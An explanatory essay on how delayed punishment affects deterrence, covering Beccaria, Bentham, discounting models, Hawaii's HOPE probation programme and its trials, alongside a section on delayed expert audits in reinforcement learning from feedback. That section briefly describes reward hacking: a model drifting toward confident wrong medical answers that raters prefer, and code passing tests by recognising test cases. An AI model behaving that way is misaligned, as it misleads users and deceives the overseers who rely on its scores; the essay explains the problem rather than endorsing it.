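# Swift punishment and late expert audits: what delay does to deterrence and to reinforcement learning from feedback

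## Why delay might weaken a penalty

Deterrence is the prevention of offences by the threat of punishment. Writers on the subject describe a punishment by its certainty (the probability that it follows an offence), its severity (how heavy it is) and its celerity (how soon it comes). Celerity has the smallest literature, although several American probation programmes are now based on it. The best known, Hawaii's HOPE programme, answers every detected violation with a prompt, short jail stay. Machine learning has a similar timing problem. Developers train language models on plentiful, cheap ratings and send a few outputs to experts, whose verdicts can arrive after the model has changed. In both settings, how much delay weakens a penalty depends on how the penalty works.

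### Certainty, severity and the neglect of celerity

The Italian jurist Beccaria argued in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that certainty prevents crime better than severity does, because a small evil that nobody escapes frightens people more than a great one they hope to avoid. He held that a punishment is sufficient if its harm exceeds the good the offender expects from the crime, after accounting for the chance of punishment and the loss of the gain. He thought anything heavier was tyrannical. He also devoted a chapter to speed, arguing that prompt punishment is both more just and more useful.

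The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* that a punishment only as large as the profit of an offence is too small, because the profit usually comes sooner and looks more certain to the offender. He proposed increasing the punishment's magnitude to make up for its lack of certainty, and increasing it further to make up for its lack of "proximity", his word for celerity.

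Later research mostly supports Beccaria on certainty, but the criminologist Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of apprehension is what deters. An arrest brings censure from family and friends and a loss of standing whatever the court does afterwards, and these informal penalties may be far greater than the formal ones. Extra severity deters much less, at least where sentences are already long. Nagin cites an analysis by David Lee and Justin McCrary of individual crime histories in Florida, where the expected penalty jumps on a person's eighteenth birthday. Offending barely changed at that age, and the small estimated drop was far from statistically significant. A state with slow courts can follow Bentham's remedy and lengthen its sentences to make up for the wait, but the added years seem to deter little additional crime.

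Celerity dropped out of most modern theories. Nagin says this is because delay is hard to measure and its effect on incentives is ambiguous even in theory (the ambiguity comes from the dread of waiting, discussed below). Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2018) add in *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* that field data seldom isolate the effect of speed, because a justice system that speeds up tends to change in other ways at the same time, and would-be offenders may never hear of the change.

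The effect of delay can be hard to separate from the effects of severity and certainty. In more than 150,000 felony decisions in Cook County, Illinois, sentences were longer when more time had passed before judgment, according to Scientific American's *Why Delays in Delivering Justice Lead to Harsher Sentencing*. Comparing slow cases with fast ones there would therefore also mean comparing heavy sentences with light ones. Experiments can have the same problem. Nagin describes a randomized trial in which the threat of a short spell in jail made people pay overdue court fines, and he takes it as evidence that certainty deters. But the threat was imminent as well as likely, so speed could explain the result nearly as well.

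Tyler (2024) reads the literature as ranking the speed of punishment (celerity) second for deterrence, behind certainty and ahead of severity. Because so few studies vary speed by itself, its rank is probably better treated as a reasonable guess than as a finding.

### Why speed could matter

Speed could matter because people give less weight to later penalties, because learners associate an act with whatever follows it closely, or because a prompt response makes detection seem more likely. Any of these explanations could be true without the others, and they would support different reforms.

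Discounting is the easiest to write down. Let $G$ be the gain from an offence, $p$ the probability of punishment, $S$ the size of the sanction, $t$ the delay in months, and $\delta$ a number below one that expresses how much weight a cost keeps when it moves a month further off. A person who weighs things up in this way offends if

$$G > p\,S\,\delta^{t}.$$

This is Bentham's rule in symbols. Take a gain of 10, a probability of 0.2, a sanction of 100 and a monthly factor of 0.9. Punishment on the spot has an expected cost of 20, twice the gain, and the person abstains. After six months the expected cost is 10.6, still just enough. After seven it is 9.6, and deterrence fails. (The exact crossing comes at about 6.6 months.)

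The condition also shows how much severity or certainty must rise to offset a delay. To keep the expected cost at 20 with a six-month delay, a legislator following Bentham would have to raise the sanction from 100 to 188. Restoring deterrence at seven months takes a much smaller change, either a sanction of 105 or a rise in the probability of punishment from 20% to 21%. In this formula, a given percentage change in certainty has the same effect as an equal percentage change in severity. The formula therefore cannot explain why certainty deters so much better than severity in the data. The explanation has to come from something outside it, such as Nagin's informal costs of arrest.

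How fast deterrence decays depends almost entirely on $\delta$. A factor of 0.9 a month is steep, since it leaves a penalty with only 28% of its weight after a year. *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence* (2016) found a less steep rate among real offenders. It used the variation in sentence length that a collective pardon created in Italy and estimated an average annual factor of 0.74. With that factor, the same example runs as follows.

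| Delay | Expected cost at 0.9 a month | Expected cost at 0.74 a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 6 months | 10.6 | 17.2 |
| 7 months | 9.6 | 16.8 |
| 12 months | 5.6 | 14.8 |
| 28 months | 1.0 | 9.9 |

At the Italian discount rate, the penalty can be delayed for more than two years and still deter. Eliminating a six-month delay raises the weight of the penalty by about 16%, which is useful but unlikely to change anyone's behaviour much. If discounting is the only reason delay matters, speed can have a large effect only on offenders much more impatient than that average. Some surely are, and the Italian estimate varies with age, education, type of crime and nationality. *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia*, another study of what happens when American offenders turn 18, infers from their small response to longer sentences that potential offenders are "extremely impatient, myopic, or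 both". But that evidence is about sentence length, and it bears on delay only if the same discount rate applies to both.

Nagin and Pogarsky (2004), in *Time and Punishment*, distinguish discounting, in which a person deliberately gives the future less weight, from poor impulse control, in which the person does not consider the future at all. Each week of delay slightly weakens the deterrent effect on someone who discounts. Someone who does not consider the future is not deterred by a penalty whether it comes next week or next year, so cutting a court's waiting time from a year to a month would not affect their behavior.

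Delay might weaken a penalty by weakening the mental association between crime and punishment, even if the offender never calculates the consequences. Beccaria argued that the shorter the interval between the two, the stronger and more lasting the association, until people see punishment as the "unavoidable and necessary effect" of the crime. Buckenmaier and colleagues point to psychological research indicating that delay usually makes a punishment less effective because its connection with the act gets lost. They also note that a clear verbal reminder of what the punishment is for can counter this. Adults in court can read such a reminder in the charge sheet, so the argument should apply less to them than to small children or animals.

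Association also applies to fewer people than discounting does. A threat can deter people who have never seen anyone punished, whereas an association has to come from experience, one's own or somebody else's. Nagin's reviews found that imprisonment, compared with sanctions outside prison, leaves later offending unchanged or slightly higher. This may not count against the association theory, because ordinary prison terms start long after the offence, when the theory expects them to teach little, but it doesn't support the theory either.

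Finally, delay might weaken a penalty by making punishment seem less certain. Deterrence depends on what people believe about their risk. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by the research arm of the US Justice Department, says police deter crime when they strengthen the belief that offenders will be caught. Suppose a probationer fails a drug test on Monday and hears nothing until June. For months the probationer has reason to think that failing a test has no consequences, and may fail several more. A response on Tuesday would keep that false impression from affecting the next decision, even if the true probability of punishment never changed.

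If speed works in this way, it deters by showing people that punishment is certain. An authority could then get most of the benefit by telling people at once that it has caught them and punishing them later. Buckenmaier and colleagues distinguish the delay before punishment from the delay before a person learns whether punishment is coming. Only the first delay matters if people simply discount future punishment. If speed instead works through perceived certainty, the second delay matters, and a probation office might get better results by spending money on faster test reports than on making jail beds available sooner.

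### The dread of waiting

All this assumes that a later punishment is easier to bear. This is plainly true of fines, since a person who pays later keeps the money in the meantime. Nagin points out that it need not be true of non-monetary punishments, because there is "nothing irrational" about wanting to get them over with. Waiting for a prison term can itself be miserable, and if potential offenders foresee this, delay adds to the punishment they expect.

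The condition above can take this in. Suppose that an offender learns of the punishment immediately and suffers a dread of size $w$ in every month of waiting. The expected cost becomes

$$p\left[\delta^{t}S + w\,\frac{1-\delta^{t}}{1-\delta}\right].$$

Delay now lowers the expected cost only if $w$ is smaller than $(1-\delta)S$. With a sanction of 100 and a monthly factor of 0.9, the break-even point is a dread of 10 a month. If someone's dread is 5 a month, delaying punishment by six months lowers the expected cost from 20 to 15.3. If it is 12 a month, the same delay raises the expected cost to 21.9 and so deters that person more. The break-even point is lower for more patient people. At the Italian discount rate it is only about 2.5 a month, or one-fortieth of the sanction.

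Jaynes and Wilson (2022), in *Dreading delayed punishment*, gave young adults scenarios that varied the type, severity and timing of a sanction, and found strong and consistent preferences for immediate punishment. The preference was weaker for financial sanctions, as Nagin's reasoning implies. The scenarios were hypothetical, and a preference about when to be punished is not the same as a decision about whether to offend. Still, the findings conflict with the assumption, in the usual argument for celerity, that people prefer to be punished later.

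Economists have not settled in theory whether delay weakens a penalty either. Buckenmaier and colleagues review studies in which people discount losses less than gains, at rates that can be positive, zero or even negative for losses. They also describe a model by Manel Baucells and Silvia Bellezza in which a punishment may hurt least after an intermediate delay, because a moderate wait gives people time to get used to the idea. Under that model, very fast and very slow courts could both deter better than courts in between.

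Beccaria also noticed the pain of waiting. He called prompt punishment more just, because it spares the accused a "cruel and superfluous torment of uncertainty". He did not mention that, by his own reasoning, this torment should also help deter crime, so his argument that prompt punishment is more just is in tension with his argument that it is more useful.

The objection applies to discounting, not to association or perceived certainty, since a person may dread a distant trial and still fail to connect it with the act, or may offend repeatedly before learning that there will be a trial. But it does mean that we can't assume, before looking at data, that faster punishment deters more.

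### Training a model on feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it produces and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more probable. When a language model is trained this way, the model is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of each token's probability given what came before it.

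A very large set of numbers called parameters determines these probabilities, and an update is one change to the parameters. In a typical round, the trainer draws a batch of answers from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the parameters so that answers scoring above the average become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely. The next batch comes from the updated policy.

Training requires a great many scores, so most of them are cheap feedback from ordinary raters, users or automatic graders. Even ordinary raters are too slow to judge every answer in a long training run, so developers often train a second model, called the reward model, on human labels to predict the score a new output would get.

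Quick feedback can reward bad outputs. Suppose a policy answers a medical question carefully 70% of the time and gives a confident, wrong answer the other 30%. If the raters prefer the confident answer, successive updates might raise its share to 35%, then 41%, and so on. The truth of the answer affects the updates only through the score. Such an answer is an exploit, an output that quick feedback rewards and an expert would reject. Another example is a computer program that passes its tests by recognising the test cases without solving the problem. The purpose of an expert audit, a slower and more reliable judgement of a small sample of outputs, is to find exploits.

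The sample is small because good verification takes time. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, call the time a system waits for feedback on a prediction its "feedback information loop". This loop takes less than a second in the best-known successes of machine learning. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, learned from about 4.9 million games, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 learned from about 5 million problems with checkable answers. Testing low-level code for a graphics processor takes 2 to 30 minutes, and a real chemical synthesis takes from an hour to several weeks. At an hour each, a million verifications done one after another would take 114 years.

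The number of possible checks grows in proportion to the number of verifiers. With $k$ verifiers, a time budget $B$ and a time $\tau$ for each check, Rozanov and colleagues put the maximum at $kB/\tau$. Ten experts who spend half an hour on each audit can do 800 in a forty-hour week. If the training run produces 100,000 outputs a day, they can audit little more than one in a thousand.

Rozanov and colleagues consider a learner that depends on the slow signal and has to wait for it. A developer with both cheap feedback and expert audits can keep updating the policy on the cheap scores while the experts do their audits. That choice creates the delay discussed here.

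### Late rewards and late labels

Most of the large machine learning literature on "delayed reward" studies how to divide a late reward among the steps of a single episode, not the kind of delay discussed here. An episode is a complete run from first move to result. In a game of Go, the players make a couple of hundred moves, and only the end of the game reveals who won, so the learner has to work out which moves deserve the credit. A language model that writes a long proof and gets one mark at the end presents the same difficulty. The policy need not change at all between the first step and the mark.

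A label from an expert audit can come late in a different sense, because the policy has been updated since it produced the output. Trainers then use the label to correct a policy that may assign the output a quite different probability. This can happen even when the output is a single word, with no steps to share credit among. Label delay is the number of updates between when the policy produces an output and when trainers use the expert's label on it. Trainers can partly allow for the change with importance weights, which compare the output's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that produced it.

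Either delay can occur without the other. If a Go program receives the result within a second of finishing a long game and updates immediately, the reward comes very late in the episode, but there is no label delay. If a model gives a one-word diagnosis and a physician reviews it two days later, while training continues, there is a label delay but no delay within the episode.

Similar notation adds to the confusion. Reinforcement learning has its own discount factor, usually written $\gamma$, which multiplies a reward once for every step between the action and the reward, just as $\delta$ multiplies a punishment once for every month of delay. But $\gamma$ applies to steps within an episode and is part of the definition of what training should maximise. It is unrelated to the number of updates before an expert's label arrives.

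Label delay is the counterpart of delay in a court, since the verdict comes after the act is complete and the offender has changed by then. But label delay is measured in policy updates rather than days. If a trainer updates the policy every five minutes, an audit that takes a week arrives 2,016 updates late. If the trainer pauses updates until the expert finishes, the same audit has a label delay of zero.

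## Hawaii's HOPE programme and its first trial

HOPE began in Honolulu in 2004, when Steven Alm, a new judge, changed how his court handled probation violations. Probation lets an offender live in the community instead of going to prison, on conditions such as staying off drugs and keeping appointments with a probation officer. Alm's programme cut the time between a violation and its punishment from months to days. It also changed several other things, so its results are hard to use as evidence about the effect of speed.

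### The problem in Honolulu

Probation officers were sending Alm motions to revoke probation, which are requests to send a person to prison, sometimes for 5, 10 or 20 years. Many of the motions listed violations going back months. According to Hawken and Kleiman's *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (2009), these delays led Alm to ask what had happened after the first nine violations if the latest was the tenth.

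Violations had usually led to nothing more than a warning. An officer who learned of one could either "work with" the probationer or give up on them and file a motion to revoke probation. More than half of the probationers with monthly appointments tested positive for drugs, and another 14% did not turn up. A motion to revoke took about four hours to prepare, so an officer who saw a dozen violations a week and reported them all would have spent roughly 50 hours a week on paperwork. Officers therefore saved their motions for people with very long records. Probationers had no reason to believe a "final warning", since earlier warnings had led to nothing.

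### How HOPE works

HOPE begins with a warning hearing. The judge tells probationers in open court, often in a group, that everyone there wants them to succeed and that they will go to jail for any violation. The hearing takes about three and a half minutes of court time per person. The idea for it came from the public defender, whose office represents many of the probationers.

Each probationer gets a colour code and has to ring a hotline every weekday morning. If the hotline announces that colour, the probationer must come in for a drug test by 2 pm. For the first two months this happens about six times a month, at random. Ordinary probationers in Honolulu took about one test a month, on a date they knew in advance. Clean tests earn a new colour with less frequent testing, eventually about once a month. (Some probationers asked to stay on the stricter schedule because they feared that they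 would start using drugs again.)

Staff test the urine on site and get the result immediately. Probationers who fail go straight into custody, unless they dispute the result, in which case they go free while a laboratory checks it. If someone misses a test, the judge issues a warrant and the police look for them. The judge warns everyone at the start that people who turn themselves in will spend less time in jail than people the police have to find.

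The probation officer then files a motion to modify probation, requesting a few days in jail, which a single recent violation can justify. A motion to revoke sets out a whole history of violations because it has to justify years in prison. The motion to modify fits on a two-page form with boxes to tick, which the officer fills in within a few minutes and faxes to the judge. The officer doesn't have to attend the hearing, which lasts about seven minutes.

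In the early years the court held about 70% of these hearings within 72 hours of the violation being detected. According to Bulman's *Hawaii HOPE*, someone who failed a morning test could be in court within a few hours. The usual sentence was a few days in jail, with longer stays for repeated violations. People with jobs could often serve the time at weekends, at least at first. After release, probationers went back on HOPE and reported to their probation officer the same day.

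The 72 hours are the wait for a ruling. Punishment often starts sooner, because probationers normally stay in custody until the hearing and the judge counts that time towards the sentence. By 2014 the court was scheduling routine hearings for the end of the expected jail stay, so probationers served their time before hearing the sentence.

HOPE judges order drug treatment only for probationers who keep failing drug tests, about 15% of participants in the pilot, though others can ask for it. Hawken and Kleiman call this "behavioral triage" because the court learns who needs treatment by seeing who cannot stop using drugs under the threat of jail.

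### Why the programme began with about 35 people

Alm's probation officers first objected that they could not report every violation, and they were right when each motion took four hours. The short form solved much of that problem, but jail beds, court hours and police time remained scarce, and a court can punish only so many violations a week. When probationers commit more than that, each violation is less likely to be punished. They then have less reason to comply, so violations stay high and the overload continues.

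For the first HOPE group, probation officers picked about 35 people whose records were so long that one more violation would have led to a motion to revoke probation. Judging by their past behaviour, they would have committed 10 or 11 violations in the first week, but officers reported three.

Suppose a court supervises 300 people like these and can punish 30 violations a week. At the old rate they commit about 90 a week, and the court can punish one in three. At the new rate they commit about 26, and it can punish them all. Either situation can last indefinitely with the same judge, jail and probationers if a one-in-three chance of punishment is too low to change people's behaviour and near-certainty is high enough.

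The court can't reach the better situation just by announcing the strict rule to all 300 probationers at once. If they don't believe it, they commit 90 violations in the first week, most go unpunished, and they learn that the threat was empty. With 35 people, the court can carry out its threat even if none of them changes their behaviour. When their violations fall, it can add more people. HOPE grew this way to more than 1,500 participants by early 2009, about one in six felony probationers on Oahu, the island that includes Honolulu. The courts added no judges, courtrooms, probation officers or jail cells. Hawken and Kleiman estimate that the programme costs an extra $1,400 or so per participant per year, mostly for treatment, and saves more than $6,000 through less incarceration.

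The capacity argument is mainly about certainty, but it also applies to speed, because an overloaded court that refuses to drop cases has to queue them, which delays punishment. The argument also suggests a problem with Bentham's advice to make up for slow or unlikely punishment with a heavier one. Hawken and Kleiman call severity "the enemy of swiftness and certainty", because defendants fight heavy penalties harder and the law requires more procedure before a court can impose them. Twelve motions to revoke take an officer 48 hours, while twelve modification forms, at five minutes each, take one hour. A court that relies on long sentences may therefore have to make punishment rarer and slower, which are the problems the extra severity was supposed to compensate for.

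### The 2007 trial

In the unit where the HOPE pilot began, the share of drug tests that came back positive fell from 53% in the three months before people joined to 9% in the first three months afterwards, while the comparison group's share rose from 22% to 33%. But officers had chosen the HOPE group for its bad recent behaviour, and people chosen at a low point tend to do better later even without help. The groups were too different at the start for the comparison to show much about HOPE's effect.

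In October 2007, Hawken and Kleiman therefore began a randomized trial in Honolulu's general probation office. Officers there supervised an average of 176 people each, about twice as many as in the pilot unit. They picked the probationers they thought most likely to fail, and a computer assigned 330 of them to HOPE and 163 to probation as usual. The two groups were similar in age, sex, ethnicity and criminal history, with an average of 16 or 17 earlier arrests per person. The researchers kept everyone in their assigned group for the analysis, including 22 people who never came to their HOPE warning hearing.

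| Outcome over one year | HOPE | Probation as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments | 9% | 23% |
| Positive drug tests | 13% | 46% |
| People with a new arrest | 21% | 47% |
| People with probation revoked | 7% | 15% |
| Average days of incarceration sentenced | 138 | 267 |

All five differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. The drug result is particularly impressive because the control group's tests were easier to pass. Members of that group knew the test dates in advance and could have stopped using drugs for a few days beforehand, yet nearly half of their tests were positive.

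The revocation and incarceration figures are weaker evidence that behaviour changed. Under HOPE a judge can answer a violation with a few days in jail, while an officer supervising ordinary probation has few options between a warning and a motion to revoke. Revocations could therefore fall even if probationers behaved as before. New arrests also fell by more than half, and that figure depends less on which sanctions are available.

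Kleiman had helped to propose testing and sanctions of this kind in 1997, so he was evaluating an idea he already favoured. Random assignment and official records limit how much that could have affected the results, but a replication by other researchers would be stronger evidence than a second analysis by the same team. Hawken and Kleiman found very similar results among probationers assigned to different judges, which is some evidence against the objection that HOPE worked only because Alm was unusually persuasive.

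### The 76-month follow-up

*HOPE II* (Hawken, Kulick and colleagues, 2016) followed the people in the trial for 76 months. Those assigned to HOPE averaged 0.91 new charges each, compared with 1.12 in the control group. The p-value was 0.09, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about 9% of the time if HOPE had no effect. Hawken and colleagues call the difference significant, but the p-value is above the usual 5% threshold.

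The share of people with any new charge was also similar, at 42% for HOPE and 47% for the control group. The gap was wider for people with more than one new charge, at 21% and 29% (p = 0.03). Comparing these figures with the one-year arrest rates of 21% and 47% doesn't show that nearly all of the benefit disappeared, because the two studies counted different things. The control group's figure is 47% in both, which would be very odd if new charges after six years measured the same thing as arrests after one. Hawken and colleagues do conclude that the difference in offending had shrunk.

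What remained was mostly a difference in drug offences.

| New charges per person over 76 months | HOPE | Probation as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Property | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Violent | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Social disorder | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Drug charges account for about three-quarters of the total difference and are the only category with a statistically significant difference. HOPE tests for and punishes drug use, so it seems to have worked best on the behaviour it targeted. The researchers had expected a larger drop in property crime, reasoning that people who stop buying drugs have less reason to steal. They suggest that drug use and property crime may be less closely connected than many people suppose.

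The prison figures still strongly favoured HOPE, with 13% of the HOPE group having returned to prison compared with 27% of the control group. This difference also affects the comparison of new charges, because people who stay out of prison have more time to commit crimes. Hawken and colleagues did not adjust for that because they wanted to estimate the effect of the whole policy.

The court later moved 35% of the control group onto HOPE, which probably makes the programme's effect look smaller than it was. Of those who moved, 15% returned to prison, compared with 32% of those who stayed on ordinary probation. This comparison is biased in HOPE's favour because people already sent to prison could no longer transfer, so the early failures all count against ordinary probation.

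### What the trial cannot separate

The trial compared two whole systems of supervision. Speed was only one of the differences between them.

| | Probation as usual | HOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Drug tests | About one a month, scheduled | Six a month at first, random |
| Usual response to a violation | Another warning | Jail |
| Time to a sanction | Often months, after many violations | Days |
| Size of the sanction | Possibly years in prison | A few days at first |
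| Message | Repeated warnings from an officer | One warning from a judge in open court |

Hawken and Kleiman acknowledge that they cannot tell whether random testing alone would have had the same effect. They also say the warning hearing seems to be the most effective part of HOPE, although the trial didn't test it separately. If they are right about the hearing, much of the benefit may have come before anyone was punished.

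Some of these changes would be hard to separate even in a better experiment. More frequent testing, for example, raises both certainty and celerity. A probationer who takes drugs is more likely to get caught, and gets caught sooner because the next test is usually days away instead of weeks.

Each of the first five violations on a person's record was about eight times as likely to bring a sanction under HOPE as under ordinary probation. The chance was about two in three under HOPE, which implies about one in twelve under ordinary probation. Suppose a sanction meant a year in prison under ordinary probation and five days in jail under HOPE. The expected punishment for a violation would be about 30 days under ordinary probation and only about 3 under HOPE. Even if the prison term came six months late, someone with the average Italian discount factor would count those 30 days as 26. The simple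 discounting formula would therefore predict more violations under HOPE.

The formula could explain the opposite result only if probationers were extremely impatient. For the two threats to be equal, a penalty would have to lose about 31% of its weight with each month of delay, leaving about 1% after a year. Some people on HOPE may be that impatient. The first few days in jail may also hurt far more than later ones, since someone can lose a job over a short stay. Or probationers may not have believed the heavier threat because they had so often seen officers fail to carry it out, which is the explanation that best fits Alm's original complaint.

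In the follow-up study, HOPE probationers who answered a survey thought that a violation was almost certain to bring a punishment. Their probation officers put the chance at about 90%. Court records showed about 65%, and even that is probably too high, because officers did not record every violation. If deterrence depends on belief, HOPE deterred people more than its actual enforcement would justify. But the researchers surveyed only 38 of the 387 people they might have reached, and those 38 may not be typical. They also give no comparable figure for people on ordinary probation, so the survey can't show that quick punishment caused the belief.

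The pilot gives another hint that people can learn from punishment without experiencing it. Ordinary probationers shared a waiting room with those on HOPE, and could see officers arrest people who had just failed a test. Some officers thought that this improved the ordinary probationers' behaviour, either because these probationers wanted to avoid being transferred to HOPE or because they didn't realise that the rule applied only to people on HOPE. If the officers were right, a comparison would understate HOPE's effect, because the control group would improve too.

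Only severity varied somewhat among HOPE's components. One judge gave an average of six weeks in jail for a first violation, while the other judges averaged one week. Hawken and Kleiman found no detectable difference in later violations. This agrees with Nagin's conclusion that extra severity adds little, and the judges moved towards shorter and more uniform sentences after seeing the result. This is weaker evidence than the trial itself because nobody assigned sentence lengths at random. Most people on HOPE also violated once or never, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether longer stays would affect the few who keep violating.

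Hawken and colleagues suggest comparing courts that serve warrants within two days with courts that take four, which would show whether the extra speed is worth paying for. Nobody varied speed within HOPE even by that much. The few studies that vary delay alone come from other settings.

### HOPE since the trial

By 2014 HOPE had about 2,200 participants on Oahu and several hundred on the neighbouring islands. It had become the standard supervision for high-risk felony probationers on Oahu. People who failed on it could go to a drug court, where a judge sees them regularly, instead of going straight to prison. Alm had stopped giving longer jail stays for most repeated violations. Judges could also end probation early for people who complied, which sometimes took three years off a five-year term.

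Enforcement had become less strict. Officers still reported positive drug tests reliably, but many used their own judgement about whether to report missed appointments. On average, officers estimated that 10% to 20% of violations went unreported, and several thought it might be as many as half. People who joined the pilot unit's programme in 2005 did better over the next five years than those who joined in 2006 or 2007. Hawken and colleagues say the reason could be looser enforcement or a change in the kind of people joining.

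Hawken and Kleiman warned in 2009 that other places might struggle to copy HOPE, because it needs judges, police, jails and probation officers to cooperate at very short notice. By January 2015, more than 20 states had similar programmes. The US Justice Department funded a four-site trial that randomly assigned more than 1,500 probationers, according to *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*.

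The Hawaii Legislature's *HB 1253* (2025) would have established HOPE by statute and put the judiciary in charge of it. The bill died in May 2026, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50. Alm started HOPE without such a law, so the bill's failure doesn't by itself end the programme. Hill (2026), in *Can Hawaiʻi Kick Meth With Gift Cards And 2-Day Jail Stays?*, reports that the state is considering both immediate punishments and immediate rewards to deal with methamphetamine addiction.

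## The four-site replication

The four-site trial tested HOPE outside Hawaii, with different judges and independent evaluators. Between August 2012 and September 2014, four counties randomly assigned 1,504 probationers, 743 to HOPE and 761 to probation as usual. Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*, found that the two groups had similar rates of new arrests and convictions and that HOPE cost more. HOPE probationers kept more of their appointments and seem to have used fewer drugs. Researchers disagree about whether these results count as a failure, and it isn't obvious why they fell so far short of Hawaii's.

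### Design

The US Justice Department paid four counties to copy the Hawaii programme under a slightly different name, Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement. Angela Hawken's team, which had carried out the Hawaii studies, trained the sites and visited them regularly, sometimes with Judge Alm. Each site also had a full-time coordinator to keep the programme close to the model. But the evaluators, from Pennsylvania State University and the research institute RTI International, were not the people who had promoted HOPE.

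Staff filled in a referral slip for each eligible probationer, then scratched off a label to find the assignment. About half of the slips had "HOPE" printed under the label, and the rest were blank there. Probationers could refuse the researchers' interviews but not HOPE itself, so the official records include people who would not have volunteered for the program. The evaluators followed those records for an average of 650 days.

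The average participant was 31 and had seven earlier arrests, but the four groups were quite different.

| County | People | Earlier arrests per person | Main source of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saline, Arkansas | 342 | 4.4 | New and recent probationers, many of them low risk |
| Essex, Massachusetts | 392 | 13.0 | People sentenced in a district court or just out of prison |
| Clackamas, Oregon | 394 | 6.0 | High-risk probationers |
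| Tarrant, Texas | 376 | 5.4 | People convicted of lower-level felonies, mostly property and drug offences |

### How swift the sites were

A copied programme may fail because the sites did not follow the original model, so the evaluators measured how closely each site did so, which they called fidelity. They used eleven requirements from the government's call for applications, covering leadership, the risk level of participants, the warning hearing, the frequency of drug tests (early and later), the response to missed tests, the type, length and certainty of sanctions, and speed, measured as the time from a violation to the hearing and the time from the hearing to the start of the sanction.

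A site met a requirement if it complied at least 60% of the time. The evaluators took this threshold from a review of 59 studies, which found measurable benefits in programmes with at least that much fidelity. Tarrant met all eleven requirements, Essex ten, and Saline and Clackamas nine each. Lattimore and colleagues call this level of fidelity good to excellent. A programme can score well without being swift, though, since only two of the eleven items concern speed. Time to a hearing was the only item that most sites failed.

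| County | Violations | Hearing within 3 days | Hearing within a week | Sanction begun within 3 days of the hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saline | 639 | 38% | 67% | 76% |
| Essex | 736 | 56% | 71% | 60% |
| Clackamas | 1,136 | 37% | 58% | 63% |
| Tarrant | 1,199 | 66% | 82% | 83% |

Honolulu held about 70% of its hearings within three days, and only Tarrant came close. Across all four counties, about half of violations led to a hearing within three days and 70% within a week. The final report's summary gives the one-week share as more than three-quarters, possibly because it leaves out people who absconded and never had a hearing. Among the hearings that missed the three-day target, the average delay was 21 days in Essex and 27 in Clackamas, and the longest was about ten months.

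The causes were mostly practical. In Saline, two HOPE officers had to do the drug tests, risk assessments and arrests themselves. A statewide hiring freeze left Essex short of probation staff. In Clackamas, the sheriff's officers had to search a large rural county for many absconders. Tarrant gave violators 24 hours to turn themselves in before the court issued a warrant.

The sanction could start late even when the hearing was prompt. If the two delays were unrelated, about 55% of violations in Tarrant and 23% in Clackamas met both three-day limits.

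These figures also leave out the time between taking drugs and failing a test. Lattimore and colleagues give the example of someone who takes drugs at a party on Friday, gives a urine sample on Monday, sees the judge on Wednesday or Thursday, and enters jail on Friday, a week after the act. They agree with the economist Philip Cook that no court can punish as quickly as a drug produces a high, so cutting the wait from months to days should help somewhat but not dramatically. They add that nobody knows how long a court can wait before a programme like HOPE loses its deterrent effect.

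The sites did much better on certainty. The share of violations that led to a sanction ranged from 91% in Essex to more than 99% in Tarrant, compared with about 65% in Honolulu, according to court records. The sites' figures and Honolulu's may not cover the same kinds of violations, since Clackamas reported 96% even though some of its absconders apparently never had a hearing. Still, punishment at the new sites was probably at least as certain as in Honolulu, though mostly slower. If certainty deters better than swiftness, as most researchers think, the new sites should not have been at a disadvantage.

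Sanctions were also mild, as the model requires, with average jail stays of four to six days. One of the Clackamas figures looks wrong, though, because only 65% of stays there met the evaluators' limit of 19 days, and if the other 35% were all longer, the average could not have been six days. The 35% may include stays of unknown length.

### Arrests, violations and costs

| Outcome | HOPE | Probation as usual |
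|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 25% | 22% |
| New arrest or revocation | 49% | 50% |
| New conviction | 28% | 26% |
| Any probation violation | 89% | 82% |
| Missed a visit to the probation officer | 30% | 44% |
| Failed to pay fees or fines | 11% | 18% |
| Went to jail | 82% | 56% |
| Average days in jail | 47 | 33 |
| Went to residential treatment | 33% | 11% |

None of the first four differences was statistically significant. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect on arrests runs from a decrease of nine percentage points to an increase of one. A small benefit is therefore quite possible, but the trial was large enough to rule out one the size of Hawaii's first-year result, when HOPE cut the arrest rate by 26 points.

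HOPE may have had a small benefit. The HOPE group averaged 0.70 arrests per person, compared with 0.82 in the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Significantly fewer HOPE probationers were arrested for a property offence (15% against 20%) or a drug offence (12% against 15%). But the evaluators compared many outcomes, and some would differ by chance. The groups also barely differed in convictions for these offences. The share with a new property conviction was 11% in both groups, and the shares with a new drug conviction were 8% and 9%.

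CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's online register of programme ratings, rates the replicated programme "Ineffective". Its entry is inconsistent about new convictions. The summary reports no significant effect, but a later passage says that the HOPE group had significantly more, at 0.50 per person against 0.3. The final report gives averages of 0.38 against 0.37 across the four sites, which is not a significant difference, and 0.50 against 0.30 in Arkansas alone. CrimeSolutions therefore seems to have presented one county's result as the result of the whole trial.

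HOPE also failed to save money.

| Period | HOPE, average cost per person | Probation as usual |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $2,908 | $1,978 |
| 12 months | $7,195 | $5,059 |
| 24 months | $14,735 | $11,413 |

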